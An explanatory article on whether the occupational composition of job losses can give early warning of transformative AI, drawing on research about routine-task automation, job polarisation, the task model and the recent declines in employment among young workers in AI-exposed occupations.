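# Occupational composition of job losses as a leading indicator of transformative AI

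## What would it mean for job losses to signal transformative AI?

Occupational composition is the share of employment in each occupation. For job losses, it is the share of lost jobs that came from each occupation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have watched the composition of job losses for early evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) is changing the economy more deeply than earlier machines did. The deepest change that forecasters discuss is called transformative AI.

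### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the comparison literally, as a permanent change in the nature of civilisation. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" has made similar words commonplace.

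Since that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which any of three developments would satisfy. In the first, AI can do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. In the second, an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives one directly. In the third, AI can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide in 2016.

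Only the last of these concerns jobs, and even that one depends on what AI can do at a competitive price. AI could meet that standard while most people were still employed. It could also become transformative through science or weapons with little change in employment, in which case employment data would give no warning.

Other forecasters define transformative AI by the loss of work it causes. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines it as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. The paper reports a survey of people who attended three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, with 164 complete responses. The questionnaire left out the phrase "transformative AI" and asked instead about "human tasks", meaning every distinct task that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could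 already do 21.5% of these tasks, and expected it to be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast for a 50% chance that AI systems could together do half of all paid tasks was ten years, or 2028. It was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

These numbers are weak evidence of when these changes will happen. Answers about the share of tasks that AI could do covered the whole possible range, and the researchers saw little value in them for quantitative forecasting. People at a conference on human-level AI expected the more extreme scenarios sooner than people at the two general conferences did, so the medians depend partly on who was surveyed. The survey also covered only AI's capabilities, so a respondent could believe that AI will be able to do 60% of paid tasks by 2028 and that few people will have lost their jobs by then. The study nevertheless appeared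 the following year as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020). A newer survey, which HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reported, did cover the job market. Its organisers asked nearly 200 economists, AI professionals, policy researchers and experienced forecasters about effects such as the share of American adults in the labour force.

What job losses can signal depends on how transformative AI is defined. If it means AI replacing half of all work, large job losses are part of the event, and the open question is whether the first few per cent can be used to predict the rest. If it means AI reaching a certain capability or changing civilisation, job losses are separate evidence of the event, and they might come before it, after it or not at all.

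### Tasks and occupations

A task is a single activity within a job, such as answering a billing query or reviewing a contract. Official classifications define an occupation as a group of jobs with similar tasks. O\*NET, the main American database of occupations, links tasks to occupations. *Evaluating the risk of job displacement by transformative AI*, by Ajimoti, Tomaz and colleagues, counts 19,530 tasks in O\*NET across 1,596 occupations.

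Machines take over tasks, but most employment statistics count people by occupation, which is much of why job losses are hard to interpret as a signal of transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee noted that AI might do half of what a lawyer typically does without replacing the lawyer. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the example of a portfolio manager. AI can easily sort the manager's emails, but managing client relationships and judging what to invest in are much harder to automate. The firm could still decide that it needs fewer portfolio managers, or it could ask the same number to see more clients. The outcome depends on how closely the easy tasks are tied to the hard ones. For example, a manager who has never looked inside a financial model may not trust its results.

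In some occupations, tasks are easier to separate and give to machines. In another of Tawil's examples, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and keeps one employee to oversee them, so most of the jobs disappear.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the thing people use it to predict, a coincident indicator changes at about the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Economists who study recessions treat building permits as a leading indicator because builders apply for them well before they hire crews. They treat the number of people on payrolls as coincident, and the average length of unemployment as lagging, because people who lose their jobs in a recession may take a long time to find new ones.

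Employment is not usually a leading indicator, because firms tend to change their workforce after something else has changed, such as their sales. The case for job losses as an early signal therefore depends on part of the labour market changing before the rest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a public tracker that uses records from the payroll company ADP, argues that some groups of workers are more susceptible to AI than others, and that trends among them can be a leading indicator of employment in the broader economy.

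Job losses in some occupations might foreshadow losses in others without foreshadowing transformative AI. A fall in the number of young programmers, for example, might precede a fall among accountants without revealing whether AI will soon do the work of scientists. Ajimoti and colleagues asked whether employment data could serve as an early warning system for AI safety risks. They matched a week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude model to Brazilian employment records from 2021 to 2024, and found no significant difference in job trends between occupations that appeared least in those conversations and those where Claude mostly assisted people. Their trend model did not fit the occupations where Claude mostly did the task itself, which matter most here, so the result does little to answer the question.

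In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A reliable leading indicator would ease this dilemma by providing evidence sooner. Some researchers already consider the usual labour statistics too slow for this purpose. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) looks for earlier signs in online discussion, on the grounds that job postings and surveys pick up changes late.

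### From a capability to a lost job

How early the signal comes depends on how many steps separate an advance in AI from a change in the employment figures. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls predicting AI's impact on labour a core machine learning problem, lists technological capability, adoption, organisational change and economic impact among the factors a forecast has to include. Put in order, and with the work of the statisticians added, these make five steps.

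1. AI becomes able to do the task. A good test score may overstate this, because a bounded exercise is easier than a whole piece of work. Tawil reports two results from March 2026: expert judges rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as equal to or better than a professional's on 83% of a set of office tasks, while the best system in a test of freelance projects that take people several days finished about 4% of them to a human standard. Stronger models have appeared since.
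2. Firms adopt it. Cost, liability, licensing rules or fear of errors may keep them from doing so. In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the most conservative estimate is that about 20% of US firms use AI at all.
3. Managers reorganise the work around it. They may leave the old arrangement in place, or fill the saved time with other duties. Factories took more than forty years to rearrange their floors to make the most of electricity, as Tawil recalls.
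4. Hiring or headcount changes. Cheaper service may bring in enough new business to keep everyone employed. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted automation technologies between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23%, largely because they used the machines to make new products.
5. Statisticians record the change. Their survey may be too small to pick up a fall among one age group in a few occupations, or the official categories may be too broad to separate the people who answer billing queries from everyone else in the office.

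If any link between an AI capability and job losses breaks, that capability never appears in the job figures. The delays at each link also add up, so the occupations losing workers in a given month may reflect what AI could do, and what managers believed about it, some years earlier.

The fourth link is further complicated because a firm that needs fewer people can either dismiss some of them or stop replacing those who leave. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the ADP payroll records of millions of American workers and found that employment declined among young workers in certain occupations, mainly because of reduced hiring. Separations (people leaving a job by any route) explained much less of the decline. A count of layoffs would have missed most of it, so "job losses" here has to include jobs that employers never offered.

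Companies can also attribute layoffs to AI when it hasn't replaced the workers. SIEPR reports that economists and industry leaders doubt many of these claims. Some of the companies seem to want cash to invest in AI, and others hired too many people during the pandemic. An analysis from Brookings notes that chief executives have an incentive to blame AI because it makes them look better than admitting to over-hiring. A layoff that pays for data centres is related to AI, but it is not evidence of whether AI can do the work of the people laid off.

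### Why the mix matters

Suppose an economy with 100 million workers loses a million jobs. If every occupation shrinks by 1%, the composition of employment doesn't change, and the most likely cause is something that affected everybody, such as a fall in spending. If customer service representatives held 400,000 of those jobs, something affected customer service in particular. The total is the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the total alone.

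Job losses in recessions tend to fall hardest on construction, manufacturing and other work that depends on purchases people can put off. A new technology causes losses in the occupations whose tasks it can do, and it can keep doing so while the rest of the economy grows. SIEPR's brief shows how economists use this difference. They rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. These similar increases look like a general softening of the job market, though the overall rise alone might have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

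Causes other than technology can concentrate job losses in particular occupations, including a rise in interest rates, a change in trade policy, or the end of a hiring boom in one industry. Firms may also wait for a recession to make cuts that a machine had already made possible, and then both causes affect the same month's figures. The occupational mix of job losses therefore narrows the possible causes but doesn't always identify a single one.

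The occupational composition of job losses also helps to compare AI with earlier technologies. Computers and industrial robots mostly took over routine work, which follows rules explicit enough to program. This helped to reduce the share of jobs with middling pay, which economists call job polarisation. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026) contrasts earlier technologies, which mainly automated routine physical tasks, with AI, which can also do cognitive and analytical ones. This overstates the difference, because the automation that people worried about a decade ago threatened routine jobs in offices as well as factories, as Brookings recalls. White-collar losses are therefore not new in themselves, and a fall in the number of bookkeepers would continue an old trend even if the software responsible is now called AI.

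The central question is whether AI is now removing work, such as drafting a legal argument or finding a bug in an unfamiliar program, that earlier machines could not do because nobody had managed to reduce it to rules. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the data so far fit either a normal technological transition or the early stages of something larger. Researchers have interpreted the data in three ways.

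Some people read recent employment figures as an early warning of transformative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call their findings descriptive rather than causal, report that by June 2026 employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Others see ordinary technological change, since Brookings finds that the occupational mix has shifted over the past three years at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. A third group sees no effect of AI yet, because in some studies demand for workers in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when interest rates were rising and before ChatGPT was released.

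## Which jobs did earlier waves of automation remove?

For most of the industrial era, machines replaced people in repetitive physical work. In the nineteenth century, however, office technology increased the demand for people to process information, and the number of clerks rose rapidly. Computers reversed this because they could store, retrieve and act on information themselves. Since about the 1970s, they have removed office jobs by taking over much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators.

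### The routine-task hypothesis

The standard account of which jobs computers removed comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Economists already knew that firms and industries with more computers employed more graduates, and many concluded that new technology favours skilled workers. Autor and colleagues pointed out that this conclusion named the correlation without explaining it. They started from the tasks people do at work, and called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line.

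"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) calls a task routine if people can write down explicit rules for doing it, however difficult or uncommon the task is. Most adults can read the scrawled handwriting on a cheque or drive through city traffic, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing either, so the paper classed both as non-routine. It quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Accurate bookkeeping is harder for most people than reading a scrawl, but its rules are explicit, so computers could do it decades earlier.

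The paper divided work into routine and non-routine, and into mental and manual, and predicted that computers would affect each of the four combinations differently.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace many workers. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
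| **Manual** | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

Workers who do non-routine mental work benefit from automation because they use the products of routine work. A lawyer who can search every relevant case writes a better brief, and a manager with current market data makes better decisions. As computers make searching and calculating cheaper, these workers' time becomes more valuable. A machine can replace part of a job without copying everything the worker does. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

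To test the prediction, Autor and colleagues measured what Americans did at work using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The researchers chose five of these scales as proxies for different kinds of work. For instance, they used finger dexterity for routine manual work, and a rating for work that must meet set limits, tolerances or standards for routine mental work. They then matched the ratings to census and survey data on employment from 1960 to 1998, and expressed each year's average as a percentile of the 1960 distribution, so that every measure starts at 50.

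Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine mental tasks fell by 8.7 points and the average for routine manual tasks by 4.3. Non-routine analytic tasks rose by 6.8 points, and interactive tasks such as managing and persuading by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had grown during the 1960s, before most firms had computers. The shift was much larger among women, whose average for routine mental tasks fell from 58.2 to 41.6, while men's fell from 50.8 to 46.6. The paper suggests that women's mix of jobs could change faster because so many women were entering the labour force.

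The industry data support the same explanation. Industries with a ten-percentage-point higher share of routine work in 1960 tended to rank about 19 places higher, on a scale of 100, in computer use by 1997. The industries that computerised most also shed the most routine mental work, and this relationship strengthened in each decade from the 1970s. It was weak and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that these industries were losing routine work anyway. However, the amount of routine work in an industry explained only about a tenth of the variation in computer use.

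Two of the paper's findings limit what the mix of occupations can reveal. First, its model accounted for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates, and almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same. A secretary in 1991 did different work from a secretary in 1977, but employment statistics counted both as secretaries. Second, the line between routine and non-routine work depends on the technology of the time. In 2003 the paper noted that creative work, general problem-solving and complex communication did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. It predicted that computers would help workers with tasks such as diagnosis, legal writing and persuasion. If employment fell steadily in occupations built around those tasks because of software, the 2003 prediction would no longer hold.

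### Job polarisation

Goos and Manning (2004), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, argued that if computers replace routine work, middle-paid jobs should disappear while jobs at both ends of the pay range grow. Routine jobs such as bookkeeping and skilled factory work require precision, so they were never the worst paid. Goos and Manning divided American workers into thirds by the pay of their occupations and found that 63% of the middle third had jobs with an above-average amount of routine mental work, compared with 37% of the bottom third and 43% of the top third. The older theory, that technology favours skill, predicted instead that the lowest-paid jobs would do worst.

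British data from the 1970s to the 1990s fit the newer prediction better. Total employment rose by 12% between 1979 and 1999, but employment in individual occupations changed far more, as these examples from the paper show.

| Occupation | Pay in 1979, relative to the median | Workers in 1979 | Workers in 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistants | 77% | 104,000 | 539,000 | +419% |
| Software engineers | 164% | 34,000 | 172,000 | +405% |
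| Checkout operators | 65% | 113,000 | 219,000 | +94% |
| Cleaners | 70% | 855,000 | 649,000 | −24% |
| Print compositors | 112% | 49,000 | 12,000 | −75% |
| Coal-face workers | 172% | 76,000 | 5,000 | −93% |

Some of these examples fit the hypothesis badly. Coal-face workers were among the best-paid manual workers in the country, and their jobs disappeared as pits closed, more because of cheaper fuels and government policy than computers. Cleaners do non-routine manual work, which computers were not expected to replace, but a quarter of their jobs went as well. Polarisation is an average pattern across some 370 occupations. It holds for men and women separately and when measured in hours instead of workers, but a single occupation can differ greatly from it.

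Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs...*, found that the share of US working hours in service occupations such as cleaning, food service and personal care rose by about 30% between 1980 and 2005, after decades of being flat or falling. They also found that local labour markets that began with more routine work adopted computers faster, and that more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs.

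The pattern in Europe is similar, with large differences between countries. *Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2011) covers hours worked in 16 countries from 1993 to 2006. On average, the share of hours worked in nine middle-paid occupations fell by 7.8 percentage points from 46%, while the share rose by 6.2 points in the eight best-paid occupations and 1.6 points in the four worst-paid. The middle-paid share fell in every country, by 14.6 points in Austria but only 1.1 in Portugal. The best-paid and worst-paid shares both grew in only eight countries. The worst-paid share fell by 8.2 points in Italy, and the best-paid share slipped in Finland, Ireland and Portugal.

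Middle-skill occupations continued to decline after 2006. The OECD's *What is happening to middle-skill workers?* reports that their share of total employment fell by more than 11 percentage points across its member countries between the mid-1990s and 2016–18. High-skill occupations gained 9 points, leaving about 2 for low-skill ones.

The growth of low-paid jobs is the less certain part of polarisation. A VoxEU column on Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK between 1992 and 2015 argues that Europe's job structure mostly upgraded, with the strongest growth in better jobs. In that analysis, even Britain's polarisation disappears when occupations are ranked by education instead of pay. Much of the difference comes from personal-care workers, who earn some of the lowest wages but are not among the least educated. Clerks and production workers lost ground under every ranking, so their decline is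 the more reliable baseline.

Firms can also send routine work abroad, which would similarly reduce the share of middle-paid jobs. Goos and colleagues tried to separate the effects of offshoring and technology. With total output in each industry held fixed, their preferred model predicted that this share would fall by 5.8 percentage points. When they removed offshoring from the model, the predicted fall was still 4.7 points, so they concluded that technology mattered more.

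That result depends on how the researchers measured routine work. Their index, based on O\*NET, rated office clerks as less routine than average and drivers as more routine. The 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues had classed record-keeping as routine and truck driving as nonroutine. The clerks' low score matters because they lost almost two percentage points of employment share in Europe, and some of that decline may appear in the model as offshoring. Researchers who classify the same jobs differently can reach different conclusions about why jobs disappeared, even when they agree on which ones did.

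### How occupations shrank

Automation can remove jobs in bursts even when technology improves steadily. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that almost all the loss of routine employment in the United States since the 1980s happened during recessions. Routine jobs did not come back afterwards, which accounts for much of the slow growth in total employment during the recoveries. The losses may be concentrated in recessions because firms put off disruptive layoffs until falling sales force them to cut costs.

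European evidence looks smoother. In an appendix to the later version of their study, Goos and colleagues plotted yearly employment in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations relative to the middle, and found mostly a trend with little sign of the business cycle. Goos and Manning found no short period in which most of Britain's polarisation occurred. These findings and Jaimovich and Siu's can both be true. The European plot averages countries whose recessions came at different times, and it shows relative employment, while Jaimovich and Siu measured the fall in routine jobs themselves.

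Given the American result, the timing of job losses in current data is a poor guide to what software can do. During a long expansion, software that can do clerical work might have little visible effect on employment, and people could wrongly conclude that it doesn't replace anyone.

Occupations can also shrink without many layoffs. Autor and Dorn (2009) found in *This Job Is "Getting Old"* that the average age of workers rose faster in occupations that were losing employment, because fewer young people entered them. Experienced workers had skills worth more in their current occupation than elsewhere, so they tended to stay. If an occupation has 100,000 workers, 4% leave each year and employers stop hiring, about 66,000 remain after ten years without any layoffs. If people usually enter at 22, the youngest worker is then 32.

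In the ADP payroll data, employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has declined mostly because of reduced hiring. Occupations also shrank through fewer young people entering them well before generative AI. This pattern is therefore consistent with automation, but it does not show that this automation differs from earlier kinds. The occupations involved and the speed of the decline are more informative about that.

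In the 1920s, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T then replaced operators with mechanical switching one city at a time, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare cities before and after the change. Ten years later, women who had been operators when their city switched were less likely to be working than operators in cities that had not, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to lower-paid occupations. Young women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have a job as before, because growth in secretarial, restaurant and other work made up for the lost jobs.

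The total employment rate for young women would have shown almost no change, although telephone operating, one of their main occupations, had collapsed. The occupational data showed the collapse clearly, but they could not show whether later cohorts would find other work. The occupation also took a long time to disappear. Mechanical switching spread between the wars, yet the 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues still listed telephone operators among the workers computers had replaced over the previous three decades.

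### Disputes about pay and skill

There is only weak evidence that middle-paid workers' wages fell relative to everyone else's, as they should have if technology had reduced demand for those workers. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) argued in *Don't Blame the Robots* that changes in American occupational employment do not correspond to changes in occupational wages, and that most of the growth in wage inequality occurred among people in the same occupation. On their account, job polarisation may have happened, but it explains little of the rise in pay inequality.

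In Britain, Goos and Manning found that the number of low-paid jobs grew between the 1970s and 1990s while pay in those jobs fell relative to pay in the shrinking middle. They called this a problem for the routine-task hypothesis, because if employers want more care assistants and fewer machine operators, care assistants' relative pay should rise. They found that women's growing participation in the labour force explained only a small part of the fall in relative pay, and suggested weaker unions, lower minimum wages and benefits that rose with prices instead of earnings as other possible causes. A UK government paper on the hollowing-out of the labour market suggested that a larger supply of workers may also have contributed, as people displaced from middle-paid jobs competed for low-paid ones alongside immigrants and people whom changes to benefit rules had pushed into work.

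On inequality within occupations, though, the British evidence goes the other way. Goos and Manning calculated that the changing mix of jobs alone could explain 33% of the growing gap between middle and low pay from 1976 to 1995, and 54% of the growing gap between high and middle pay. When they also included the actual changes in each job's median pay, the figures rose to 51% and 79%. They argued that economists had found so much inequality among apparently similar workers because earlier studies grouped people by age and education but not by job. The published version (Goos and Manning, 2007) kept the first pair of estimates, at about one-third and one-half.

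These calculations start from the change in the job mix and do not establish its cause. The wage dispute therefore does not cast doubt on the decline of clerical and production work, but it weakens the case that technology caused it. An occupation can shrink because demand for its workers falls or because their supply falls. Usually only a fall in demand also lowers their wages, so it helps to look at pay alongside job losses.

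Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argued that demand for people who solve problems and manage others stopped growing around 2000 and then fell, even as the supply of graduates kept rising. Graduates took lower-skilled jobs and displaced less-educated workers, some of whom left the labour force. The routine-task hypothesis implies that cheaper computers should instead keep raising demand for skilled work. One interpretation of the fall is that firms needed many skilled people to build and install computer systems, and fewer once the systems were in place.

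Lu (2019), in *Technology and Employment*, proposed a different mechanism with a similar effect. Computers had become able to do some tasks that only skilled workers used to do, so new technology replaced part of a skilled job while supporting the rest, and demand for high-skill jobs grew more slowly. If either account is right, weak demand for graduates began long before ChatGPT. A slow market for young professionals after 2022 could then continue a trend some twenty years old, which a comparison starting in 2019 or 2021 would not reveal.

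### Churn since 1880 and new kinds of work

This polarisation took place during a fairly stable period for the American labour market. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) measures how much the occupational mix changed in each period since 1880, using a calculation closely related to the dissimilarity index that researchers have applied to the years since 2022. It finds less change between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period. The decline of farming and the spread of steam power and electricity had moved far larger shares of workers between occupations, although those shifts took decades.

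Brookings found that the job mix is changing about as fast as it did after 1996. This is weak evidence of an upheaval, because 1996 began an unusually calm period by the standard of the past 140 years. Even a much faster rate of change could be ordinary by the standards of the early twentieth century.

Deming and colleagues also found that polarisation in the United States has ended. In recent years the shares of both low-paid and middle-paid occupations have fallen while the share of high-paid ones has grown. Low-paid service jobs stopped expanding, and employment in retail sales fell by about a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Jobs in science, engineering and especially software grew strongly. Much of this happened before generative AI was in wide use, so a departure from polarisation is not by itself evidence of an effect of AI. The growth of software jobs also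 makes a later fall in programming employment harder to interpret, because the fall starts from an unusually high level.

Over the long run, new jobs have replaced most of those that machines removed. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies since the 1980s and concluded that other effects of technology typically more than offset the replacement of workers. Some people found jobs making or running the new machines, while lower prices and higher incomes increased demand elsewhere. Low-skill, production and manufacturing workers still lost out. The review mainly compares how many studies support each effect, so it is better evidence of the effects' direction than of their size. Studies that measured technology through productivity tended to find net job losses.

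Much of the offset came from kinds of work that had not existed before. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022) tracked these through the index of about 30,000 job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. Staff add a title when enough people report work that was previously rare or unknown. "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Most Americans now work in specialties added after 1940. Few of these are wholly new activities. A solar electrician is an electrician with extra expertise, so the finding mostly reflects existing occupations branching out.

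From 1940 to 1980, new kinds of work appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations, which later shrank. Since 1980, they have appeared mainly in well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. People who lost a clerical job in 1960 could often find a new kind of clerical job, while those who lost one in 1990 were more likely to have to move into higher- or lower-paid work.

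To explain where new work arises, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1940 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as augmenting workers' output if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform. A 1999 method for strengthening fingernails counted as augmenting beauty workers, and a 1976 machine for processing mail counted as automation. New job titles appeared and employment grew in occupations with many augmenting patents. Automation patents did not predict new titles, and employment fell in the occupations they affected. Both kinds of patent often affected the same occupations, because rising demand for a service rewards inventors of both.

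The results suggest that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly over the last four decades than it did before 1980, while augmentation has not raised demand any more strongly than before. The researchers caution that their patent measures are too imprecise to prove an acceleration. If the estimate is right, the balance was already shifting against workers before generative AI, so a further shift would not by itself be evidence of a new trend.

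The Census Bureau revises its index only once a decade, and a new job title has to become common enough for its staff to notice. Monthly surveys can show a fall in an established occupation within a few months or years. Early in any wave of automation, official figures will therefore tend to show which jobs are disappearing well before they show the new kinds of work that may replace them.

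## Which jobs should shrink first as AI becomes more general?

AI learns from examples and can do work that nobody has reduced to rules, so predicting its effects requires a broader theory than the routine-task hypothesis. Most economists start from the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in a series of papers starting in 2018.

### The task model

The model treats an economy's output as the result of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Employers give each task to whichever is cheaper, and better technology adds to the tasks machines can do.

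Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, pays $70 of it in wages, and always spends the same share of its income on each task. Machines then take over tasks that used to earn people $7. If output stays the same, the wage bill falls to $63, a loss called the displacement effect.

Employers chose the machines because they cost less, and that saving can offset the lost wages. If the machines do the work for 30% less, the economy saves about $2 in every $100 and can produce about 2% more. Demand for the remaining human tasks grows with output, which raises the wage bill to about $64. This gain is the productivity effect. In this example it is too small to make up the loss, since output would have to grow by 11% to bring the wage bill back to $70. The worst technology for workers is therefore one just cheap enough to replace them, while a far cheaper machine may leave them better off.

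The third effect is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage. If new tasks raised workers' share of output from 63% to 69%, the wage bill would return to about $70. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that had appeared since 1970. These jobs paid more than extra jobs in existing lines of work because they required new and scarce expertise.

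Sufficiently general AI may end reinstatement, the creation of new work for people as old work is automated. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks people can, and argue that new jobs mostly recombine very small tasks that people already did. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to define the desired output, read the result, judge it and decide whether to try again. If AI could do each of these tasks, it could also do prompt engineering as soon as the job was created.

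### Why the most affected occupation may grow

AI can do much of an occupation's work without shrinking the occupation. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price also halves. The effect on jobs then depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales grow by a factor of 2^ε, and each unit needs half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 0.5 × 2^ε = 0.5^(1 − ε).

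| Elasticity of demand | Price | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | No change | −50% |
| 0.5 | −50% | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | −50% | +100% | No change |
| 1.5 | −50% | +183% | +41% |

The same AI would therefore cut employment by 29% in one occupation and raise it by 41% in another. A company needs one payroll run a month no matter how cheap payroll becomes, whereas many people who would like a lawyer cannot afford one. On this reasoning, payroll clerk jobs should decline before lawyer jobs, even if AI is equally good at both.

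The result changes if labour is only part of the cost. If it makes up half, halving the labour needed per unit lowers the price by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54% and employment falls by 23%. Employers would keep the same number of workers only if the elasticity were about 2.4. Greater demand therefore does little to protect workers who account for a small part of a product's price, because saving on their labour barely lowers it.

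Customers may also spend what they save on something else, as they did in earlier waves of automation, and that spending may create jobs in an industry that uses no AI.

### Bottlenecks and linked tasks

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one weak link can ruin the value of everything else. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who uses weak links to explain why a modern desktop computer, with about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, has not made its owner 100 million times more productive.

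Economists represent weak links with a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their simulations, which implies that a free and unlimited supply of a task that accounts for 2% of spending raises total output by only about 2%. If the free tasks account for half of spending, output doubles, and at 90% it rises tenfold. Because most of the gain comes from the last tasks to become free, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Until then, people who do the remaining tasks become more valuable.

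*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the same idea within a single job, where the worker has a fixed amount of time and the value of the finished work depends on the product of the task qualities. If a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks and AI takes over one at the quality the worker used to achieve, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. Assuming quality rises in proportion to the time spent, the value of the finished work rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. An index that scored this job as one-quarter exposed would make the worker seem at risk, even though the worker's time had become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on one another in this way.

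This protection ends when machines can do the last of the four tasks. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the technology improves smoothly. Such an occupation could keep its workers through years of AI progress and then lose many of them quickly.

How much of a job is done with AI depends on the order of its tasks as well as on how many of them AI can do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose AI can do five of a job's ten steps. If the five come in a row, a worker can hand them over together and check the result once. If they alternate with human steps, the worker has to brief the AI and check its output five times, and may find it easier to do everything by hand. In existing patterns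 of use, the paper finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the steps next to it, and that scattering the steps AI can do lowers its use in the job as a whole.

There is some evidence that employment in an occupation depends on both its average exposure to AI and how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. A customer service chatbot affects most of what a service agent does, for example, while software that files expense reports affects one small chore. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used CVs to identify staff who built AI applications at American firms, and matched the applications to each occupation's tasks from 2010 to 2023. A rise of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a rise of one standard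 deviation in concentration increased it by about 7.5%.

The net changes were small, partly because firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. Food preparation workers also lost share, although AI did almost none of their work. Their employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly. An occupation can therefore shrink relative to others without being exposed to AI. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to apply to generative AI, but their data end before most firms had used generative AI.

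### Beginners and tacit knowledge

Language models learn from text, so they should be best at knowledge that people have written down. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which client exaggerates or why the last redesign failed. This would make AI a closer substitute for beginners than for their managers, so beginners should lose work first. The recent decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations fits this prediction.

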